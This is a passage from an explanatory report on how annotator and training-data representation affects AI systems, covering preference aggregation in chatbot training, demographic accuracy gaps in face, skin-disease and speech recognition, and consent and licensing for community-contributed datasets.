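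The gap shrinks by more than half, so the reward model has learned that the public is more divided. But a language model that maximises the score still gives answer A every time, so the 30% who prefer B get the same answer as if nobody had asked them.

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, so the size of the gap can matter somewhat. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, the ideal result of training is odds of e^(gap/β) in favour of A, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.85, the model would give A 70% of the time, matching the public. But developers often choose a much weaker penalty. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.05 in most of their runs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. With the same gap,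 that value makes the ideal odds in favour of A more than 20 million to one.

A representative sample changes the answer when it reverses the majority, which is most likely when people are closely divided. A small group can rarely reverse it. Suppose 3% of a city's residents claim housing benefit and none of the chatbot's old annotators did. If the city recruits claimants at exactly that rate and they all prefer B, they will reverse the result only where fewer than about 51.5% of the other annotators preferred A. In ModelCitizens, the mixed labels did nearly as well as labels from group members alone, but members had half the votes on every post, far more than most of the eight groups would have in a representative sample.

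Recruiting representative raters may therefore change nothing unless the developer also changes how it combines their ratings.

### Other ways to combine ratings

One option is to stop looking for a single best answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews methods that try to represent disagreement and sorts them by three aims. These aims would apply to the benefits chatbot as follows if 70% of people thought a claimant whose payment has stopped should phone first and 30% thought she should appeal at once.

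| Aim | What the chatbot does | What a developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out both courses and the reasons for each | That it covers the views people hold and doesn't invent others |
| Steerable pluralism | Recommends appealing at once to a claimant who says she wants a formal record | That the advice is what people with that priority want |
| Distributional pluralism | Recommends phoning in 70% of conversations and appealing in 30% | That the shares match those of a stated population |

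Presenting both views works well when the user has to decide, though it makes answers longer. Matching the public's proportions is useful for a model that predicts survey results, but it would be a strange way to advise claimants, because the advice each one received would depend on chance. Steering gives the most individual answers if users state what they want. If the developer supplies a label such as "Muslim woman" instead, the model's answer may reflect a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a changed answer only shows that the label had an effect. To show that the effect was right, the developer has to compare the answer with what people in the group prefer, and check that the model doesn't give different answers on questions where groups agree.

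A model can predict overall opinion accurately while being badly wrong about groups. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group support an option, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its overall prediction of 50% is still exactly right. A model can also leave out a small minority with little effect on its overall accuracy. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, it misplaces only a tenth of the total but never gives the answer that one person in ten wanted.

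If the system has to choose one answer, developers can still replace the average with a rule that protects the worst-off group. Suppose claimants, who make up 3% of raters, give answer A 2 out of 10 and answer B 5, while everyone else gives A 8 and B 6. The average favors A, at 7.8 to 6.0. Comparing each answer's lowest group score favors B, because 5 is higher than 2, but the other 97% then get an answer they like somewhat less.

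Coyne describes research prototypes with related aims. A method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prioritizes the groups the model serves worst. In "jury learning", by Gordon and colleagues (2022), software models each annotator separately. The developer then chooses which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury and in what proportion.

These methods give the developer more decisions to make, including what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. Of the 70 works in their review, only 29 specified both what a model should do with disagreement and whose real opinions it should reflect.

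### Answers that annotators never see

A better rule can't recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the least bad, and the data will record that she prefers secular comfort.

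To see how often this might happen, the researchers gave 21 models the same requests that the 15,000 people had seen. GPT-4o, whose labels had matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time, scored the answers on the two contrasts. The models' English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Their answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers.

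The 41% probably overstates how badly the models suit people, because it leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. People did so in 61% of choices in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Many people were evidently content with the default, at least for everyday requests. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, people's preferences moved towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in every country still leaned towards survival values. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be different for current models.

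Developers usually generate the options for annotators by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Zhang and colleagues instead told the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60% and 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

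They then tested whether the wider choice affected training. The GPT-4o judge replaced human annotators and always chose the answer closest to a particular value. If training worked, the new model's answers should reflect that value more than the original model's did. The table shows how often they did for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with DPO. A score of 50% means no change.

| Value the judge looked for | Repeated answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
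|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Varied answers from a single model worked better than the original PRISM answers, which were ordinary answers from 21 models. PRISM had recruited people from all over the world, but the answers they could choose from left out much of what might divide them. The varied answers did better for nearly every method and value that Zhang and colleagues tried. In one exception, they put examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of retraining it, and the varied answers made it less inclined towards survival values. The experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from varied answers, but because the same judge chose the answers and marked the results, it doesn't show that users would like the resulting models.

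The team used varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. A separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Their instructions were to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

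Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI, but report that they fell short. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, and about 77% of the US annotators had a degree. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected 2,215 people who were roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so low pay is unlikely to explain the imbalances. Publishing the data doesn't commit Meta or anyone else to training a product on them.

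### Survey answers instead of annotators

PLURAL avoids the recruitment problem by not using annotators. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers questioned nationally representative samples totaling 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and gave language models each person's demographic details and answers. The models then generated everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not, for a total of about 500,000 comparisons.

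The team then trained separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. On a test based on a different study of national cultures, the trained versions' average error was 16% to 28% lower than the original model's. The survey answers seem to have helped, because when the researchers generated Indian data from invented personas instead, error fell by only 7%, compared with 18% for the same amount of PLURAL data.

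For the human evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Share preferring the PLURAL model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Over a model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The results for Brazil could be due to chance, and so could the overall lead over Community Alignment. The evaluators also chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country, not the one they liked better, so a stereotyped answer might do well. One evaluator described an answer as "quintessentially Indian". The researchers used the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

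Training again removed most of the differences between groups, even with representative data and a separate model for each country. The five models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries. A simpler method, which trains the model only on preferred answers, kept 30%.

PLURAL may be a cheap way to make models less American, but it's hard to call that participation. The survey respondents answered an interviewer's questions about religion, work and family. None of them rated a chatbot, and they can't correct the preferences a language model wrote for them. A developer might also refuse to adopt some of those preferences, since Agarwal and colleagues kept the views of respondents who think men have more right to a job than women.

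### What annotators are for

Whether annotators should be representative depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their choice is a reason to change the model even if the designers disagree.

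| Role | Who should rate | What disagreement among them means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has made a mistake |
| Evidence about facts, including harm | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Probably a mistake, or a harm that only some people can see |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | The public is divided, and the developer should record how |
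| Authority | A random, representative sample | The dispute needs a fair rule, such as a vote |

Whether annotators are representative matters little if their job is only to apply the designers' judgment. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. They tended to reject annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Recruiting applicants from a representative sample would have achieved little, because this test would have removed many of those with different views.

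To learn about harm, researchers need a diverse sample more than a representative one, because people in different situations notice different harms. This is the best justification for treating group members' verdicts as correct in ModelCitizens. Measuring public opinion does require a representative sample, like the one in the YouGov survey. OpenAI's 2025 ranking study also gathered opinions without giving participants authority.

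Coyne thinks annotators have authority only if they represent the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. He compares such a group to a small legislature. One objection is that the developer hires the annotators, writes their instructions and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions. But laws often protect those agencies from a minister who dislikes a ruling, while a company can hire other annotators. Coyne counts jury learning as an example of the authority model, though the developer also chooses the jury.

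Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. An annotator who reads that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply the company's standards, her own or the public's, and different annotators will guess differently. Coyne also warns that a company might claim to have followed independent experts or the public while its staff kept control. Such participation-washing would also shift the blame for a harmful answer onto people who had no power to prevent it.

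His main recommendation is to divide the rating among different groups. For the benefits chatbot, welfare lawyers could check whether the answers state the appeal deadline correctly, claimants could judge whether the tone is humiliating, and a representative group of residents could decide how strongly the chatbot should encourage people to claim. The city would have to say in advance, for each group, what happens if its staff disagree. If staff can overrule the residents whenever they like, the residents are only supplying evidence, however carefully the city selected them.

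## Does data from under-represented groups make AI work better for them?

Annotators who disagree about a chatbot's answer may all be right, because they want different things. Many other AI systems do tasks with one correct answer, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person or whether a mole is cancerous. These systems can make more mistakes about some groups than others. The usual explanation is that they learned from too few examples of those groups, so developers usually try to collect more. Extra data has often reduced the errors, but experiments that vary the mix of groups while holding the total amount of data constant show that equal numbers of examples don't produce equal accuracy.

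### How a good average hides a failing group

A system's overall error rate is the average of each group's error rate, weighted by the group's share of the test. If the error rate is 1% for 90% of the people tested and 30% for the other 10%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A buyer who reads "96% accurate" can't tell from that figure that the system fails 30% of the time for one person in ten. If the smaller group made up only 1% of the test, the overall rate would drop to about 1.3%, even though the system would work no better for anyone.

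*Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* reports how well language models that accept images classified burn patients' skin as light or dark. Since 81% of the photographs showed light skin, a program that always answered "light" would have scored 81%. One model scored about 91% overall, but it correctly classified 95.2% of the light-skinned patients and only 72.4% of the dark-skinned ones.

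Developers need data from small groups both as training data, the examples a system learns from, and as test data, the examples kept back to measure its errors. Adding dark-skinned patients to the test data can reveal that a system makes more errors on them, but it doesn't change the system. The gap may close if developers add these patients to the training data, but nobody will know whether it has unless the test data include enough of them too.

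A representative sample often contains too few people from a small group, so test designers include more of them than their share of the population and report each group's results separately. Separate results can reveal differences that overall accuracy hides. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) trained skin-cancer models on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images, then tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. Overall accuracy was about 72% on both collections, but precision, the share of cancer warnings that were correct, differed markedly between lighter and darker skin.

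### Faces

In the best-known test of this kind, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined three companies' software for guessing whether a face is male or female. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one earlier collection of test photographs and 4.4% of another, according to Gizmodo. At 7.4%, even a 35% error rate among these women would add only 2.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection from photographs of African and European members of parliament, of whom 46% were dark-skinned and 45% were women. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of the dark-skinned women and Face++'s misclassified 34.5%, while both misclassified fewer than 1% of the light-skinned men.

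All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. A re-audit published in 2019 tested these versions on the same photographs and added two companies.

| Company | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
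| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced data. That is plausible, but the companies didn't publish their training data, so other changes to the software may have contributed. The large gaps at Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit didn't cover, suggest that being named in it pushed companies to act. But neither was tested in 2017, so it's unknown how much they had improved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for dark-skinned women, compared with 17% in the re-audit, because it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

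Progress in guessing people's gender doesn't guarantee progress in recognising individuals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. One test measures how often an algorithm wrongly matches good photographs of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce about one false match in every 33,000 comparisons overall. The best-performing algorithm in March 2025 produced about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 for West African women over 65. For the ten best performers, false matches were on average about 23 times as common among West Africans as among Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common among women as among men.

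These ratios may overstate the effect of a person's appearance, because photographs from some countries may have worse lighting or more wrong names attached, and the figures for narrow groups are noisy. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation that in practice the company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. The Federation also traced successive algorithms from eight companies. Three (Toshiba, Idemia and ROC) had reduced their ratios for region, sex and age, SenseTime's had grown, and the other four had mixed results.

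Police searches work differently, because the software compares one photograph with a whole database, or gallery. Being well represented in the gallery makes a group worse off, because each extra person is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes one algorithm that raised about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another that raised no more than three times as many for any group as for Eastern European women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an algorithm equally accurate on both groups would raise roughly three times as many false alarms for East Asian women. Any difference beyond that comes from the algorithms.

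Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a newer test set for several kinds of computer vision. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, with detailed labels for features such as pose, lighting and hairstyle (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Models tended to do worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, but the pattern varied. One face detector did best on a group of light-skinned Asian women, and another on a group of African women.

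The detailed labels also helped the researchers look for causes. Three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to the wider variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could make the model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces. FHIBE is too small to diagnose errors this way for every group. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer.

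### Skin disease

Medical research gives some of the clearest evidence that retraining can help. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) tested how well leading models separated malignant from benign cases, using a new set of 656 images of skin conditions across a range of skin tones, with every diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. The models scored 27% to 36% lower than in their original tests, and all did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. After further training on the new images, the gap between light and dark skin closed.

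That result shows the gap wasn't inevitable, but the images for retraining and testing came from the same collection, so the gain may not hold in another clinic. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, also finds a gap, and estimates a difference of 0.07 between lighter and darker skin on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

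A new clinic's patients may differ from those in the training data in their diseases as well as their skin tone. Most large image collections focus on skin cancer, while many poorer clinics mainly see eczema, scabies and infections. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. A model trained on 35,346 cancer-related images had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) of 0.62 on familiar conditions, but only 0.21 on a collection of mostly unfamiliar ones. Guessing among the seven categories would have scored 0.14. On 656 images of biopsied lesions, where skin tone varied but the task was always to tell malignant from benign, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and the worst group wasn't always the darkest.

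The study can't show that skin tone hardly matters, because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images and the two comparisons used different tasks. The biopsied images and the collection of mostly unfamiliar conditions also both came from the US, although the question is about clinics elsewhere. But a larger study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It tested a Google model on cases from a new setting and found that the model's errors were associated with particular conditions, not with patients' demographics. The model was 71% accurate on photographs that patients had taken themselves, and 79% accurate when the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the original data.

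A clinic that contributes its own images supplies both the missing skin tones and the missing diseases, so it doesn't have to work out which matters more. The clinic may not need many images. Kunwor and colleagues gave a model already trained on a wide range of skin images ten labelled examples in each of the seven categories. The model scored 0.41, slightly better than the 0.36 it had reached with the full training set.

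Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether models stay fair when they move to a new hospital, using X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They adjusted models to even out errors across groups in the original data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose internal features carried less information about patients' race, age or sex tended to stay fairer. The study added no new data, so it doesn't test whether more diverse images would help. The results show that a hospital should measure each group's errors on its own patients before relying on the developer's figures.

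### Speech

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain it. The researchers suspected that the systems had learned from too few recordings of Black speakers, but they couldn't retrain the companies' systems to check.

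The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collected recordings from people whose speech was affected by Parkinson's disease and used them to retrain a speech recogniser. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a standard recogniser got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers and 36.3% for people with Parkinson's. After further training on recordings from 211 participants, the error rate for a separate group of 42 fell to 23.7%. This was a reduction of about a third, but the error rate was still roughly seven times the standard recogniser's rate for typical speakers.

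### Changing the mix while keeping the amount the same

Most before-and-after results don't show whether the mix of data itself matters. When a developer adds images of a group, the total amount of data also grows, and more data usually helps everyone. Researchers have to hold the total constant to measure the effect of the mix.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models on 89 different racial mixes. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each, and only the shares of the source dataset's four racial categories changed. The models judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of one type of model, in per cent, on each category of test faces.

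| Training mix | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 40% African, others equal | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 40% Asian, others equal | 71.2 | 71.6 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| 40% Caucasian, others equal | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

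The balanced mix left a nine-point accuracy gap between Caucasian faces and both African and Asian faces. Raising the African share from 25% to 40% improved accuracy on African faces by almost three points, as the usual explanation predicts. Raising the Asian share by the same amount did not improve accuracy on Asian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues give no margins of error for these mixes, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. In a second experiment, models trained only on Asian faces were 71.8% accurate on Asian faces, compared with 76.4% for models trained only on the faces of the same number of Caucasian people.

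One possible reason is that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs. The dataset contained equal numbers of people from each category, but the pictures in some categories were less useful preparation for the test.

Research on skin disease and face recognition also suggests that training on equal numbers of images from each group isn't enough to make AI work equally well for them. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on lighter skin and another on darker skin, using the same number of images for each. The model for lighter skin was better at telling melanoma from another skin cancer on all four measures reported in a later review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. *Exploring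 Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of photographs of each sex, but the accuracy gap between the sexes persisted.

Balanced training data is not always necessary. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examined a model whose developers had not tried to balance its training data, and found that it told African-American faces apart at least as well as Caucasian ones.

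When the size of a training set is fixed, more data for one group means less for another. In the table, when the share of African faces rose from 25% to 30%, African faces gained 1.3 points and Caucasian faces lost 1.4. A developer can also equalize accuracy by making the system worse. In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) removed White people from a training set and left the other groups unchanged. The gap between groups narrowed, but accuracy fell for every group, including those the change was supposed to help. Developers should therefore publish each group's error rate as well as the gap. Outside an experiment, they can often avoid the trade-off by adding images of one group without removing any of another.

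### When the data are wrong as well as scarce

Cameras cause some errors that no training set will fully correct. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can leave dark-skinned people underexposed, and that a camera which can't adjust for very tall or short people photographs them at an awkward angle. The system then fails to match two pictures of the same person. False matches between different people happen even with excellent photographs, and NIST lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. An airport whose gates fail to recognise dark-skinned travellers should probably check its lighting before collecting more training data.

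The labels on training images can also be wrong. The researchers who assembled the 656 biopsied images found that dermatologists, who often label training images by eye, were also less accurate on dark skin. Adding thousands of images labeled this way would repeat the dermatologists' mistakes, and a test set labeled the same way would count those mistakes as correct. Labels for skin tone are doubtful too. Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that it was never meant as a general measure of skin tone.

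More data helps least when the system predicts the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers estimated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More records from Black patients would only have made the software better at predicting the lower spending.

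The invented city's fraud score could have the same fault. If investigators visited one district more often than others, they would record more fraud there even if its residents cheated no more than anyone else. Adding more files from that district would reinforce the error. Claimants who remember the visits might notice this, which is a reason to ask for their views on the data as well as to collect data from them.

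### Should a group want to be recognised more accurately?

Critics object that some systems harm people when they work as intended. The Chinese government uses face recognition to watch Uyghurs, and the Israeli government uses it to track Palestinians. Better training data on either group would make that surveillance more effective. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more images of marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility". Mihalcea and colleagues urge developers to ask when equal representation would harm a group.

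The main reply is that inaccurate surveillance also does harm. By March 2026 there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after false facial recognition matches, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man. Greater accuracy would have solved only part of the problem, because the police also had no corroborating evidence and steered the victim towards identifying him. The Federation points out that people are also poor at catching the software's mistakes, because it tends to fail on faces that humans find hard too.

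The objection applies less to test data than to training data, because a group can help expose a system's errors without helping to fix them. Campaigners cited *Gender Shades* when they called for limits on police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over racism, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. However, an argument based on inaccuracy no longer holds once the software improves. People who object to being watched at all need rules that restrict use regardless of accuracy, such as the bans on police face recognition in San Francisco and Boston.

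The case for collecting more data is strong when the people who supply it may benefit directly, as with phone unlocking or melanoma detection. But a watch list aimed at a minority can hurt people in that minority whether its matches are right or wrong, so a promise of equal accuracy is a weak reason for them to supply photographs.

### Consent, pay and the risk of being recorded

Developers can obtain data about a group without involving anyone in it. Most large face collections came from the web. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a collection of supposed celebrities that included people who merely had to maintain an online presence. Its makers later withdrew it. Efforts to correct bias have repeated the problem. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which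 cover copyright, but the people in them had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other collections used to test fairness. Only four mentioned consent from the people shown, and seven had been withdrawn by their makers. FHIBE's participants agreed to specific uses, including the processing of their biometric data, and can withdraw their images at any time without losing their pay. Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible to keep the collection's size and variety. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time the task took.

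This costs far more than taking pictures from the web. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which it published 10,318, and about $450,000 more for checking, legal work and a data platform. That comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. A large company can afford this for a test set, which needs thousands of images. At the same price, a training set of ten million images would cost around $740 million. Buying in bulk and reusing the platform would reduce the price, but Xiang and colleagues say researchers still need to find a way to collect training data ethically at that scale.

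Good pay and a right to withdraw don't give participants a say over the systems that companies test on their faces. FHIBE's participants chose whether to contribute, while Sony decided what to collect and which uses to allow. (Communities that record minority languages have sought more control than this.)

Testing for bias also requires records of people's race, age or health. Researchers often guess these from photographs, and the guesses can be wrong and hurtful. FHIBE's participants described themselves instead. They gave their pronouns rather than their gender identity, which is more private, and their ancestry rather than a racial category, since those categories change from country to country. Disclosing a disability or pregnancy was optional, and Sony published only totals for those. Self-description makes the labels more accurate, but also more revealing if they leak. Some of FHIBE's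 1,234 groups contain a single image, so a few traits could identify one person. Sony forbids users to identify participants, but the rule only protects them if users obey it.

Keeping sensitive data away from the developer is one safeguard. NIST keeps its photographs private, runs companies' algorithms on them itself, and publishes error rates for each group. In the invented city, claimants could tell an outside evaluator their ethnicity or disability. The evaluator could report only the fraud score's error rates for each group, so no investigator would see an individual's answers. NIST's method doesn't solve the problem of consent, however, because its demographic tests use visa and border photographs, and a traveller who refuses to be photographed may not be able to travel.

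## Who controls the data that communities contribute, and what do they gain?

Unlike the people in Sony's images, groups that record minority languages have tried to decide for themselves who can use their recordings. These recordings are community-sourced data, meaning data that community members knowingly create, donate or sell for AI use. The projects differ in who grants access, who can withdraw the data and who gets paid.

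### Giving recordings away

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice, a website where volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a legal tool that gives up copyright, so anyone can use them for any purpose without asking or paying. Nobody can revoke that permission later.

Common Voice had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages in December 2025 (*Release live*, 2025) and added another 598 hours in June 2026. A determined community can build a large collection quickly. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) traces the growth of the Pashto collection from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours at the end of 2025. Mozilla doesn't pay the volunteers. It puts their number at 750,000, while Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports more than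 a million.

Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, began in 2019 and also relies largely on volunteers. Members collect and label text in their own languages, so the people who supply the data often write the research papers too. By 2020 they had produced translation tests for more than 30 languages. Each team chooses its own licence. The one for MasakhaNER, a set of news articles with the names of people and places labelled, excludes commercial use. Contributors mainly gain skills, co-authorship and better tools. In 2022 Adelani and colleagues found that a few thousand good translations could greatly improve how well large existing models translate African news, so a small community dataset can be valuable to the companies that build such models.

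Models built for one African language can also beat a general model from a large company. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compared the two kinds on recordings about adolescent health in three Ghanaian languages. The table gives word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words.

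| Language | Model built for that language | Google's Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Dagbani | 56.4% | 96.8% (Gemma 4) |
| Ewe | 64.0% | 114.4% (Gemma 3n) |
| Twi | 62.2% | 132.3% (Gemma 3n) |

The test used only 50 recordings per dataset, but the gaps are large. Gemma is a general language model, so a commercial product designed for speech might do better. The local models still make more than one error for every two words, which is far too many for health advice.

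### Letting contributors set terms

When companies began training generative AI on open datasets, some Common Voice communities asked who was benefiting. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some still wanted full openness, while others wanted more control, transparency or money. Mozilla responded with the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that opened in November 2025 and is now a separate British social enterprise. People who upload a dataset can share it freely, limit it to research, restrict it to certain countries or charge for it.

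By May 2026 more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets on the platform, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). Uploaders can require each downloader to apply for access and explain the intended use. If they charge $1,000 for a licence, they will receive all of it, and the buyer will pay the platform another $50. But payments hadn't started by June 2026, so the platform has yet to show that communities can earn anything this way. The rights belong to whoever uploads the dataset. If a university uploads villagers' recordings, the university sets the price and receives the money, and the villagers depend on what it has promised them.

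Dholuo, a Kenyan language, now has one dataset under the usual CC0 terms and another, DhoNam, under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). African legal scholars designed NOODL to give users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones. The German development programme FAIR Forward paid for DhoNam's collection, although its *Catalog of Open Source AI Datasets, Models & AI Systems* (2026) promotes data that anybody can reuse. Creative Commons, which wrote CC0, has also been discussing licences like NOODL with African researchers, according to *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026).

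### Te Hiku Media and the CARE principles

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five tribes. It has been archiving its broadcasts since 1990, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori with little influence from English. To make the archive searchable, it needed software that could transcribe Māori, and more recordings to train that software. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

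Te Hiku holds the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, which allows only uses that benefit Māori. The licence promises a collective benefit rather than a wage for each reader. In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, the technologist Amber Craig, who is Māori, explains the thinking behind such rules. She describes information as a living treasure with its own ancestry, which people look after but don't own. On this view, a speaker can't sell her grandmother's way of talking, because it also belongs to her relatives and descendants.

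The CARE principles, which Indigenous researchers published in 2019, express similar ideas in more general terms:

- Collective benefit: the people as a group should gain from the use of their data.
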